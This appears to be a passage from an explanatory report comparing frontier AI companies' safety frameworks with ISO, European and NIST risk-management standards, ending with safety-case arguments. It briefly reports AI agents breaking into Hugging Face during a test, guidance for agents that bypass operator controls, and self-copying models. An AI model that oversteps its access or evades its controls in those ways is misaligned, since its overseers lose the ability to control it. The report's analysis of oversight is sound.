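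Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in addition to the documents that accompany new models. An outside review is required only if the public report omits important information and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. A model that had crossed only a biological threshold would not need one, though the Trust could request it.

### The biological weapons threshold at three companies

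All three companies have a threshold for a model that helps people who have limited skills or resources cause mass harm with biological weapons. For Google DeepMind, the table gives the wording of version 3.0.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version in force | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Wording taken from | 3.4 | 2 | 3.0, 22 September 2025 |
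| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the model helps them do | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Create "known biological or chemical threats" | Cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
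| Point of comparison | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | A set of reference scenarios |

Anthropic and OpenAI define the user in their capability thresholds by skill, while Google DeepMind defines the user by resources. A model that helped only an experienced virologist working alone in a garage, who has few resources but is not a novice, might reach Google DeepMind's threshold without reaching OpenAI's. A model that helped only a rich group with no scientists might reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

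The baseline for comparison can matter even more. If one novice in 100 could make a known agent with the tools of 2021, and each new model raised that number by one, six in 100 could succeed with the fifth model. That is an increase of one over the previous model, but of five over OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 tools. Anthropic's threshold does not state a baseline, so an assessor would first have to agree on one with the company.

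OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording also differs in the harmful act it covers. A model that gave excellent advice on making an agent but none on spreading it could meet OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's, which also requires significant help with deployment.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a higher threshold for new weapons. A model reaches Anthropic's if it could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. The team must be able to use the model for the whole process, from design to dissemination, and the weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. For this threshold, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. OpenAI's "Critical" level requires only that the model enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, so a model that supplies one decisive idea might qualify.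 A model would also reach this level if it could complete the whole process of making a known, regulated agent without human help. Under Anthropic's policy, that ability might count only towards the lower threshold because the agent is not new.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have different plans for models that reach the higher threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including security at roughly level 4 on RAND's security scale, which is meant to stop most attacks by the most capable state hackers. It does not commit to adopting these measures unilaterally.

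The frameworks also define the most serious harms differently. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, without giving a figure. Both describe harm on a far larger scale than California's definition, which sets its threshold at more than 50 people. Anthropic addresses the Californian definition in a separate compliance document.

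### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The table shows the main revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Version | Strengthened | Relaxed | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Dropped the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below | Capabilities do not fall naturally into levels |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Set stronger requirements for reducing severe risks | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones | Safety will increasingly depend on the right safeguards in real use |
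| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders | Mass misuse is more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Added Risk Reports and public safety goals | Stopped promising to keep its own risk acceptable whatever rivals do | A careful company's pause could leave the least careful ones setting the pace |
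| Anthropic 3.2 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and required disclosure of every redaction | Limited the guaranteed readership of full Risk Reports to 200 employees | Some information is too sensitive for all staff |

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI set conditions for adjusting its safety requirements in response to rivals. It undertook to confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

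Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. The company also narrowed the framework's thresholds, called critical capability levels, to the threats that need the strictest treatment, saying that this addressed risks in proportion to their severity (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels in some areas, a tighter security standard and a section on governance. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall, but the governance section as thin and outside accountability as limited.

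Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made the largest change. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic still promises to delay models past the automated research threshold in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It makes no equivalent promise for cases where a careless rival is close behind, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too.

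Anthropic's automated research threshold shows how hard it can be to write a stable rule. One way to reach the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or the speed at which models improve, so in April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant the speed at which models improve. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured by computing power and better algorithms combined, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

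In July Anthropic changed the definition again, narrowing it to exclude cases where AI doubles the speed of research but other sources of progress run out, so that models improve no faster than before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The companies have also begun to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the new laws in California and Europe, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. According to Constantin (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, after the Hugging Face breach.

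### Does a rule bind a company that can rewrite it?

Developers argue that the science changes too quickly for fixed rules, and Anthropic's early experience supports this. Its first policy required tests every three months. Anthropic once finished three days late and said the extra time had improved the tests, whereas the short interval was forcing teams to rush. It had also planned to apply stricter safeguards to any model that could copy itself and survive without human help, but later concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify them. Prescriptive safety rules in Britain had likewise failed to keep up with new technology.

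Critics object that the companies have changed their promises as well as their methods. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, without the detailed ASL-4 warning tests it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the change appeared in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the main version history. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

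The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep its earlier promise to hold back dangerous models. But he argued that people had relied on that promise and that breaking it would make future agreements between companies and governments harder. Because Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, he concluded that the whole arrangement depends on trust. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found that OpenAI's sections on safeguards contained almost nothing about how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked, so the document was a weak commitment even before anyone revised it.

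The developers' scientific argument is convincing for test methods and lists of safeguards. It does not explain the main change in version 3.0, which Anthropic attributed to competition. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would make the world less safe. However, it also had competitors in 2023, so its original promise was always weakest when keeping it would require the greatest sacrifice.

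When revising a standard, a body that follows the World Trade Organization's code normally opens the draft to comment for at least 60 days. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's safety framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the revised version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not see a new rule until it applies.

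The timing of a change to a safety framework matters most when a model is nearly ready for release. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released the first model to need it. The change may have been correct, since insider theft seems a less likely route to mass misuse than a jailbreak, but the timing could raise suspicion that the company changed the standard to suit the model. Waymo avoids this suspicion by approving its targets before an evaluation starts. An AI company could similarly judge each model by the version of its framework in force when testing began.

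By November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for rules that would also bind their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits. He considers voluntary commitments insufficient by themselves, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common thresholds, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in training that September. Common thresholds would remove much of the reason for the clauses about rivals if someone outside the companies could check which developers had reached them.

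### References to standards and safety cases

The frameworks borrow little from formal safety standards. Anthropic's current policy refers to RAND's security levels but to no ISO or IEC standard, although in 2024 the company planned to align how it manages its security programme with ISO 27001, the information security standard. The current policy also suggests that standards organisations or auditors could review developers' safety arguments, and that countries should try to harmonise their "standards of evidence".

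Safety cases have had more influence. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy drew on safety case methods to assess capabilities and safeguards. Under the current version, developers should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, in whatever form they choose. The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on AI systems that might act against their developer's intentions looks much like a safety case, although the policy does not require one. It has eight numbered claims, two with sub-claims, and a list of limitations.

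Google DeepMind makes the firmest promise about releases. According to ConductAtlas, its framework requires an internal governance body to approve a documented safety case before a model with critical capabilities becomes widely available.

OpenAI wants safety assurance to start earlier, during training. In July 2026, its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release review could have stopped them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework for them. It also acknowledged that month that they would be hard to make as rigorous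 as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By 18 November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

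## Frontier AI frameworks measured against risk-management standards

AI developers wrote their frameworks with little reference to formal standards, although both deal with finding risks and deciding what to do about them. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with several standards, chiefly these four:

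- **ISO 31000** gives guidance on managing any kind of risk in any organisation.
- **ISO/IEC 23894** adapts that guidance to AI. It follows the clauses of ISO 31000 and adds material on AI where necessary, according to the OECD.
- **ISO/IEC Guide 51** is for committees that have to deal with safety in the standards they write.
- **ISO 14971** covers risk management for medical devices.

The table shows what each of the comparison's six headings would mean for the delivery robot and gives the nearest equivalent in a frontier AI framework.

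| Heading | The delivery robot | A frontier AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management system | A manager with the authority and budget to halt deliveries | A responsible officer, a safety committee and rules for revising the framework |
| Risk criteria | No more than two serious injuries per million deliveries | Capability thresholds |
| Risk identification | A search for hazards, such as pedestrians, kerbs and battery fires | Usually a fixed list of severe risks |
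| Risk analysis | Multiplying three rates to estimate injuries | Mostly tests of what the model can do |
| Risk evaluation | Comparing the estimate with the criterion | Deciding whether the model has reached a threshold |
| Risk treatment | A second sensor, or no night deliveries in winter | Safeguards against misuse and theft |

Ziosi and colleagues worked from published documents and accept that companies may do more internally. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the framework versions in the comparison, while OpenAI's is still in force.

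### Responsibility and risk criteria

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies accountable for checking how well it does so. The frameworks usually assign the work to a named officer or group, and some add an oversight body, such as a committee of OpenAI's board. Most frameworks are vague about resources, which the standards treat as essential, so a company could satisfy many of them with a safety officer who has no staff.

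The standards also call for continual improvement of the system's suitability, adequacy and effectiveness. The frameworks provide for updates, but an update can weaken a framework, as some did in 2025 and 2026.

The frameworks go further than general risk-management standards on incident reporting and outside testing. Microsoft has channels for staff to report serious incidents, and Anthropic has its own incident procedures. ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly cover incident reporting, although it is routine in the safety management systems of older industries. OpenAI's framework provides for third-party evaluations and stress tests, which risk-management standards rarely mention. However, each company decides when to involve outsiders and how much to disclose.

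The standards are furthest ahead of companies' frameworks on risk criteria. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, keep its measurements consistent, and treat combinations of risks. Several high-risk industries go further and set numerical limits. In aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

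Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, mostly in words, and are only implicitly connected to the severity and likelihood of harm. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely explain why they chose a particular threshold. They count Anthropic among the most explicit because it modelled its levels on those of biological laboratories, but that explains only why there are levels, not why each begins where it does. It is also unclear whether thresholds in different areas represent equal risks. A model at a company's top level for biological weapons might be far more dangerous than one at its top level for automated research.

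The comparison with aviation makes the standards look slightly better than they are, because the one-in-a-billion figure comes from aviation regulators and ISO 31000 contains no such number. Behrens and Özcan also draw lessons from nuclear energy and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, arguing that AI risk management need not start from nothing.

The standards also expect an organisation to describe the intended use of its system before it sets criteria, which is difficult for a general-purpose model because it has no single use. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that a company start with the models it uses internally, because it knows that setting well. For public models, it could learn about uses from customer contracts and from monitoring after release.

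### Finding and analysing risks

Under the standards, an organisation identifies risks by looking for sources of risk, possible events and effects on different groups of people, and it records the limits of its knowledge. Most frontier AI frameworks instead start with a list of risks that the company has already chosen, so the standards' approach to risk identification is better.

OpenAI includes a risk in its framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Meta's conditions are similar but do not include measurability. Requiring measurability is understandable because a threshold is of little use if nobody can test for it, but it could also exclude a severe risk simply because no test exists yet. Under ISO 31000, OpenAI would at least have to record that gap.

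The standards define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while ISO 14971 combines the probability of harm with its severity. The second definition suits frontier AI better, because harm to strangers might barely affect a company's objectives, which may include profit. OpenAI uses marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues want any future standard for frontier AI to state how it defines risk and, if it uses marginal risk, to specify the baseline.

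Engineers have standards for particular techniques for identifying risks, such as IEC 61025 for fault trees. Researchers have done little to test how well these work for frontier AI. The frameworks mention red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses, but it is often unclear whether the aim is to discover new risks or to test existing safeguards. Meta does more than most, using threat scenarios and workshops with outside experts to look for emerging risks.

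The company frameworks give better guidance than Guide 51 on how to test a model. Anthropic and Microsoft start with a quick assessment and run deeper tests if the model shows signs of dangerous abilities. This saves effort when there are many risks to check, and Guide 51 has no equivalent. Google DeepMind tests models together with scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work through long tasks, because users are likely to add it too.

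The standards go further than the company frameworks on most other parts of the analysis. They recommend combining several techniques, and ISO 31000 also calls for checking how well existing safeguards work. ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to reuse the analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating what the differences between the devices could change. Anthropic and Meta both use other models as points of reference, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the companies evaluate differences in this way. Such an evaluation would matter if, for example, a new model had the same virology score as the old one but could also order laboratory supplies.

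The frameworks' most important omission is risk estimation, the step that uses test results to work out the likelihood and severity of harm. A model's score on a virology exam does not show how many more people could build a weapon, or how many would try. Companies that use several tests also seldom explain how they combine the results.

### Deciding what to do

The word "evaluation" causes confusion. AI developers use it for a test of a model, which the standards would class as analysis. In the standards, risk evaluation means comparing the estimated risk with the criterion.

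The frameworks are more decisive at this point. Meta's thresholds lead to one of three outcomes: stopping development, not releasing the model, or releasing it. ISO 31000 offers broader options, including doing nothing further, analysing the risk again and keeping existing controls. However, Guide 51 calls for evaluating the risk both before and after adding safeguards, which separates choosing the safeguards from approving the release. Of the five companies, Microsoft does this most clearly.

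The standards also require organisations to document the result and validate it at the right level of the organisation. The frameworks often refer decisions to senior staff but rarely describe what information those staff receive or how they compare it with the thresholds. This gap has narrowed since Google DeepMind added explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable and Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports.

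The frameworks give much more practical detail on risk treatment than the standards do. They describe misuse filters, fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's behaviour) and staged release, which seldom appear in standards such as ISO/IEC 23894. The standards contribute an order of priority. Under Guide 51, designers should first make the product inherently safe, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users.

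For biological weapons, inherently safe design might mean leaving dangerous research out of the training data. Classifiers that block requests would be guards, and usage rules would be information. The four layers of protection that Anthropic planned against misuse are all guards. A developer that followed Guide 51 would have to explain why it had not removed the dangerous knowledge. It might have a good reason, such as vaccine researchers needing the same knowledge.

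The standards also require organisations to plan how they will put safeguards in place and to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it is not, they have to do more. OpenAI is one of the few companies to explain how it selects safeguards and judges whether they are sufficient. Meta assesses residual risk before a release, and Microsoft considers whether a model's benefits outweigh that risk.

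*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes a similar approach, scoring 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores make the frameworks easier to compare, but the total depends on the weights. A framework with excellent governance and no risk estimation could score the same as one with excellent risk estimation and no governance.

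### One threshold, two levels of risk

An invented example shows why risk estimation matters. Suppose that criminals attempt 100 attacks with biological weapons each year, that 0.1 per cent of them succeed, and that each success kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths per year is:

100 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 100

A new AI model then raises the success rate to 0.3 per cent, so expected deaths rise to 300. If there were only 10 attempts a year, the same model would raise expected deaths from 10 to 30.

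| | 100 attempts a year | 10 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without the model | 100 | 10 |
| Expected deaths with the model | 300 | 30 |
| Deaths the model adds | 200 | 20 |
| Chance of at least one success in a year, with the model | 26% | 3% |

The model has the same abilities in both columns. If a company set its capability threshold at tripling an attacker's chance of success, the model would reach it in both cases. But if the risk criterion were no more than 50 added deaths a year, the model would meet it with 10 attempts but not with 100.

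An estimate also shows how strong the safeguards must be. With 100 attempts, they would have to remove three-quarters of the increase in the success rate to cut the added deaths from 200 to 50. A capability threshold can trigger safeguards, but it doesn't specify how much they must reduce the risk.

Developers can reply that nobody can estimate these inputs reliably. Mass-casualty biological attacks are too rare to provide a dependable success rate, and tests measure how much a model helps with laboratory tasks, which are only part of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, says its members are still working on better methods for threat modelling, standard capability tests and checking safeguards. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) nevertheless propose quantitative metrics and clearly defined thresholds,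 because they think AI companies lack the rigour of other high-risk industries.

The developers' reply is a convincing argument against a single precise figure, such as the leak rate in the Nimrod safety case, which was badly wrong. It is less convincing against a range. If experts could agree only that there would be between 10 and 100 attempts a year, the model would add between 20 and 200 deaths. Anywhere in that range, it would meet a criterion of 500 deaths and miss a criterion of five. The uncertainty would affect the decision only if the criterion lay between 20 and 200, and the company would then know that it needed better information on the number of attempts. But if the range ran from one attempt to 10,000, the estimate would be of little use in making the decision.

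People can also refute a numerical estimate, whereas a phrase such as "additional expected harm at severe scale" is hard to test. When a company releases a model just below a threshold without the extra safeguards, it assumes that the remaining danger is acceptable, even if it avoids estimating that danger.

Companies are poorly placed to estimate how many people will attempt an attack. Intelligence agencies know more, and a shared range of estimates from them would prevent each developer from choosing a convenient one. In the meantime, developers can still follow ISO 31000, which does not require numbers. Ziosi and colleagues ask for a link to severity and likelihood, an account of the uncertainties and a reason for choosing a qualitative or quantitative approach. A developer could provide all of these without predicting a number of deaths.

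### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Committees are writing standards that could close some of these gaps, and companies can already use one of them, ISO/IEC 42001. Published in 2023, it covers the management system of an organisation that develops or uses AI. It requires the organisation to establish roles, risk processes and a cycle of continuous improvement, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

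A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate is evidence that the company has the arrangements the standard requires and uses them. It does not show that a particular model is safe or that the company's thresholds are strict enough. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's safety case programme has the same limit. Ziosi and colleagues did not examine the standard in detail, because risk management is only one part of what it covers.

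An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough for European law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires. For example, BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) notes that the Act calls for a strategy for complying with the law, including how the company will have its system assessed, and that ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to this.

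SC 42, the committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001, is also working on testing. At its April 2026 meeting in Singapore, it considered ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard on benchmarks and red-teaming for generative AI. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore proposed the standard and that more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended the meeting. Standard tests would make companies' results easier to compare, but they would not by themselves show how much risk a given score represents.

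SC 42 also has a preliminary project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) names Gealy as the editor of both. He works at the non-profit SaferAI and is the second author of the Ziosi comparison, so the comparison's recommendations may well reach the people drafting the standards. One of its authors therefore also has a professional commitment to standards.

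Another gap concerns who is responsible for risks. Several companies may be involved in one AI product, and ISO's *New Work Item Proposal* on generative AI pointed out that no standard defined which of them should deal with which risks. Making a company responsible for a stage it does not control would be inefficient. The gap matters for frontier models because the company that trains a model often sells it to others, who build it into their own products.

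### The European committee

In June 2021 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The European Commission has asked it for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. These standards are for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The EU relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models, so the new standards will not directly govern how a frontier developer writes its framework. A risk-management standard could still be a useful template for such a framework.

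JTC 21's meeting in Norway in May 2025 brought together more than 300 experts from 24 countries, alongside over 1,000 specialists from the national committees that follow its work, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025).

The work fell far behind schedule. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, says this was partly because such a diverse committee had to agree. He adds that the EU had asked for standards in areas that had no established good practice. Much of frontier AI safety would also lack established good practice.

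CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies adopted in October 2025. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

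The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems that CEN and CENELEC approved in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Following a cited standard brings a presumption of conformity with the parts of the AI Act that it covers.

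### NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

In the United States, much of the work takes place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that mainly publishes voluntary guidance. Standards committees may later adopt or adapt this guidance. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a revision to remove references to misinformation and diversity, as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) records.

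In February 2026 nine industry associations asked the government to keep the core structure of the AI risk management framework, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They valued it as a common language, and companies had already invested heavily in using it. This is a practical argument for harmonisation, because changing shared terms becomes expensive once many companies have built their procedures around them.

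NIST's newer documents deal with narrower subjects:

- **Benchmarks.** A draft on automated testing of language models, NIST AI 800-2, was open to comment until 31 March 2026 (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).
- **Statistics and monitoring.** NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistical analysis of test results, and NIST AI 800-4 collects current practices and problems in monitoring AI after release.
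- **Agents.** NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* began in February 2026 and aims to promote standards led by industry.
- **Incidents.** In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing.

The AI incident response practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says they include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. Official guidance has therefore begun to catch up with company frameworks, which were ahead of the general standards on incident response in 2025. NIST also plans to update its main guide to computer security incidents and may add a separate part on AI that causes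 harm without an attack. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part in the workshop behind these plans.

INCITS 594202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, is the American project closest to a standard for company frameworks. In June 2026 INCITS, an accredited American standards developer, invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The project covers the whole process of managing risk, including the risk that a model will help someone create advanced cyber or biological threats. The announcement gave no completion date.

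The Frontier Model Forum is not a standards body, but much of its work has a similar purpose. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists four areas of work: biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI itself and frontier AI frameworks. In April 2025 the Forum started a series of technical reports on the frameworks, and it has invited outside researchers and organisations to help refine and harmonise how companies implement them. Developers can agree on such reports more quickly than a committee can agree on a standard, but nobody outside the Forum has to approve the reports.

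### Five-year reviews

ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC does so at intervals of three to 12 years. On ISO's schedule, ISO/IEC 42001 would come up for review in 2028. AI developers release new models several times a year and often revise their frameworks too. A committee that agreed on a list of tests in 2023 would have taken little account of agents that work on their own for hours.

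The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) lists the late standards as one of the reasons. Opponents of a rule therefore have an incentive to prolong the drafting of standards, although Smith's explanations are enough to account for the European delay without that incentive.

Some parts of a standard can be revised more slowly than others. The current edition of ISO 31000 dates from 2018, yet Ziosi and colleagues used it in 2025 to find important omissions in the frameworks. The duties to justify a risk criterion, record a decision and assess residual risk do not depend on how models work. A committee could put lists of tests and safeguards, which need to change with the models, in separate documents that it revises every few months. These documents could have a less formal status, like BSI's PAS 1881 for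 vehicle trials.

A smaller group of countries could also move faster. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groups: the signatories of the Seoul Declaration on AI, a group built around the United States and China, and the wide membership of SC 42. It concludes that different groups would suit different kinds of standards. A few governments with good technical institutes might agree on a test method within months, but other countries would have less reason to accept their judgement of how much risk is tolerable.

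### Who writes the drafts

Another worry is that AI companies will dominate the committees and write rules that suit them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21, but the Commission had told it that it held no documents showing them.

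This makes the complaint hard to confirm or dismiss. JTC 21 has hundreds of experts, but one cannot tell from that number how many work for large AI companies or for consultants those companies pay. The work is also hard to follow from outside. According to the AI Standards Hub, anyone who wanted a clear picture of the drafts used to need insider access to meetings or had to piece together fragments of minutes.

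The European Commission told the Ombudsman that standard-setting was a private activity and that it could not interfere with the technical content. It has other means of control, however. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small companies and groups that represent society. The Commission also reviews each finished standard and can refuse to cite it, in which case the standard brings no presumption of conformity. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object.

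People from consumer groups and non-profits also take part. Experts from ANEC, which represents consumers, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Gealy, who comes from a non-profit, co-edits the European standard on AI risk management. An editor has considerable influence over a text, but a company that can send several people to every meeting has a different advantage.

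The risk of capture looks greater for the American frontier standard. It covers the few companies that build the most advanced models, and the Frontier Model Forum, which those companies support, has been prominent in the project from the start. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, promoted the project in the official announcement and was due to chair a public session on it in July 2026, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum also offered NIST its members' expertise for a standard on testing AI.

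Excluding the developers would create a different problem, because few other people have tested the most advanced models or run safeguards for them. Leaving the work to government would not guarantee openness either. Under an American executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency helps set a classified standard for models with advanced cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders cannot catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. The White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

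A balanced committee may still avoid the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable. The mixed panel that approved UL 4600, for example, left that decision to each company. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that deciding which risks are worth accepting for the benefits of AI requires public discussion. If the committee for the American frontier standard leaves the decision to developers, a company could follow all six steps of risk management and still accept a level of risk that most of the public would reject.

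## Safety cases for frontier AI and the safety engineers' objections

A company can follow its frontier AI framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if it set its capability thresholds too high. A safety case can expose this mistake, because its author has to argue that a particular model is safe enough, not just that the company kept its own rules. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed using frameworks and safety cases together. If a framework requires no extra safeguards for models below a threshold, for example, the safety case must explain why those models are safe without them.

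Buhl and colleagues thought that safety cases would suit regulators too. Frontier AI changes too quickly for officials to write detailed rules with much confidence, and developers know more about their models than officials do. The cost would fall on a few companies, most of which can afford it. But companies may keep parts of their cases secret, and reviewers may judge similar cases differently. As methods mature, regulators could turn them into precise rules for ordinary models and keep safety cases for the most capable ones.

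A safety case in this proposal has a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In one sketch, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million per year. Nobody could demonstrate this from experience, because 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million years of use without such an event, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for self-driving cars. The developer would have to rely on understanding how the model works. Buhl and colleagues say developers do not yet have that understanding, and expect early safety cases to use broad, qualitative objectives instead.

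Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, gave a much looser example limit, a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the deployment period. If deployment lasts a year, this limit is 10,000 times as high as the earlier one, for harm on a similar scale. Both figures are only illustrations, but if two developers each adopted a different one, they could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

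### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds, which they explain by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond.

| Argument | The robber | The AI system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Is a baby | Could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards | Tests may miss an ability |
| Control | Is in jail | Could not cause one with the existing safeguards | Somebody may get round the safeguards |
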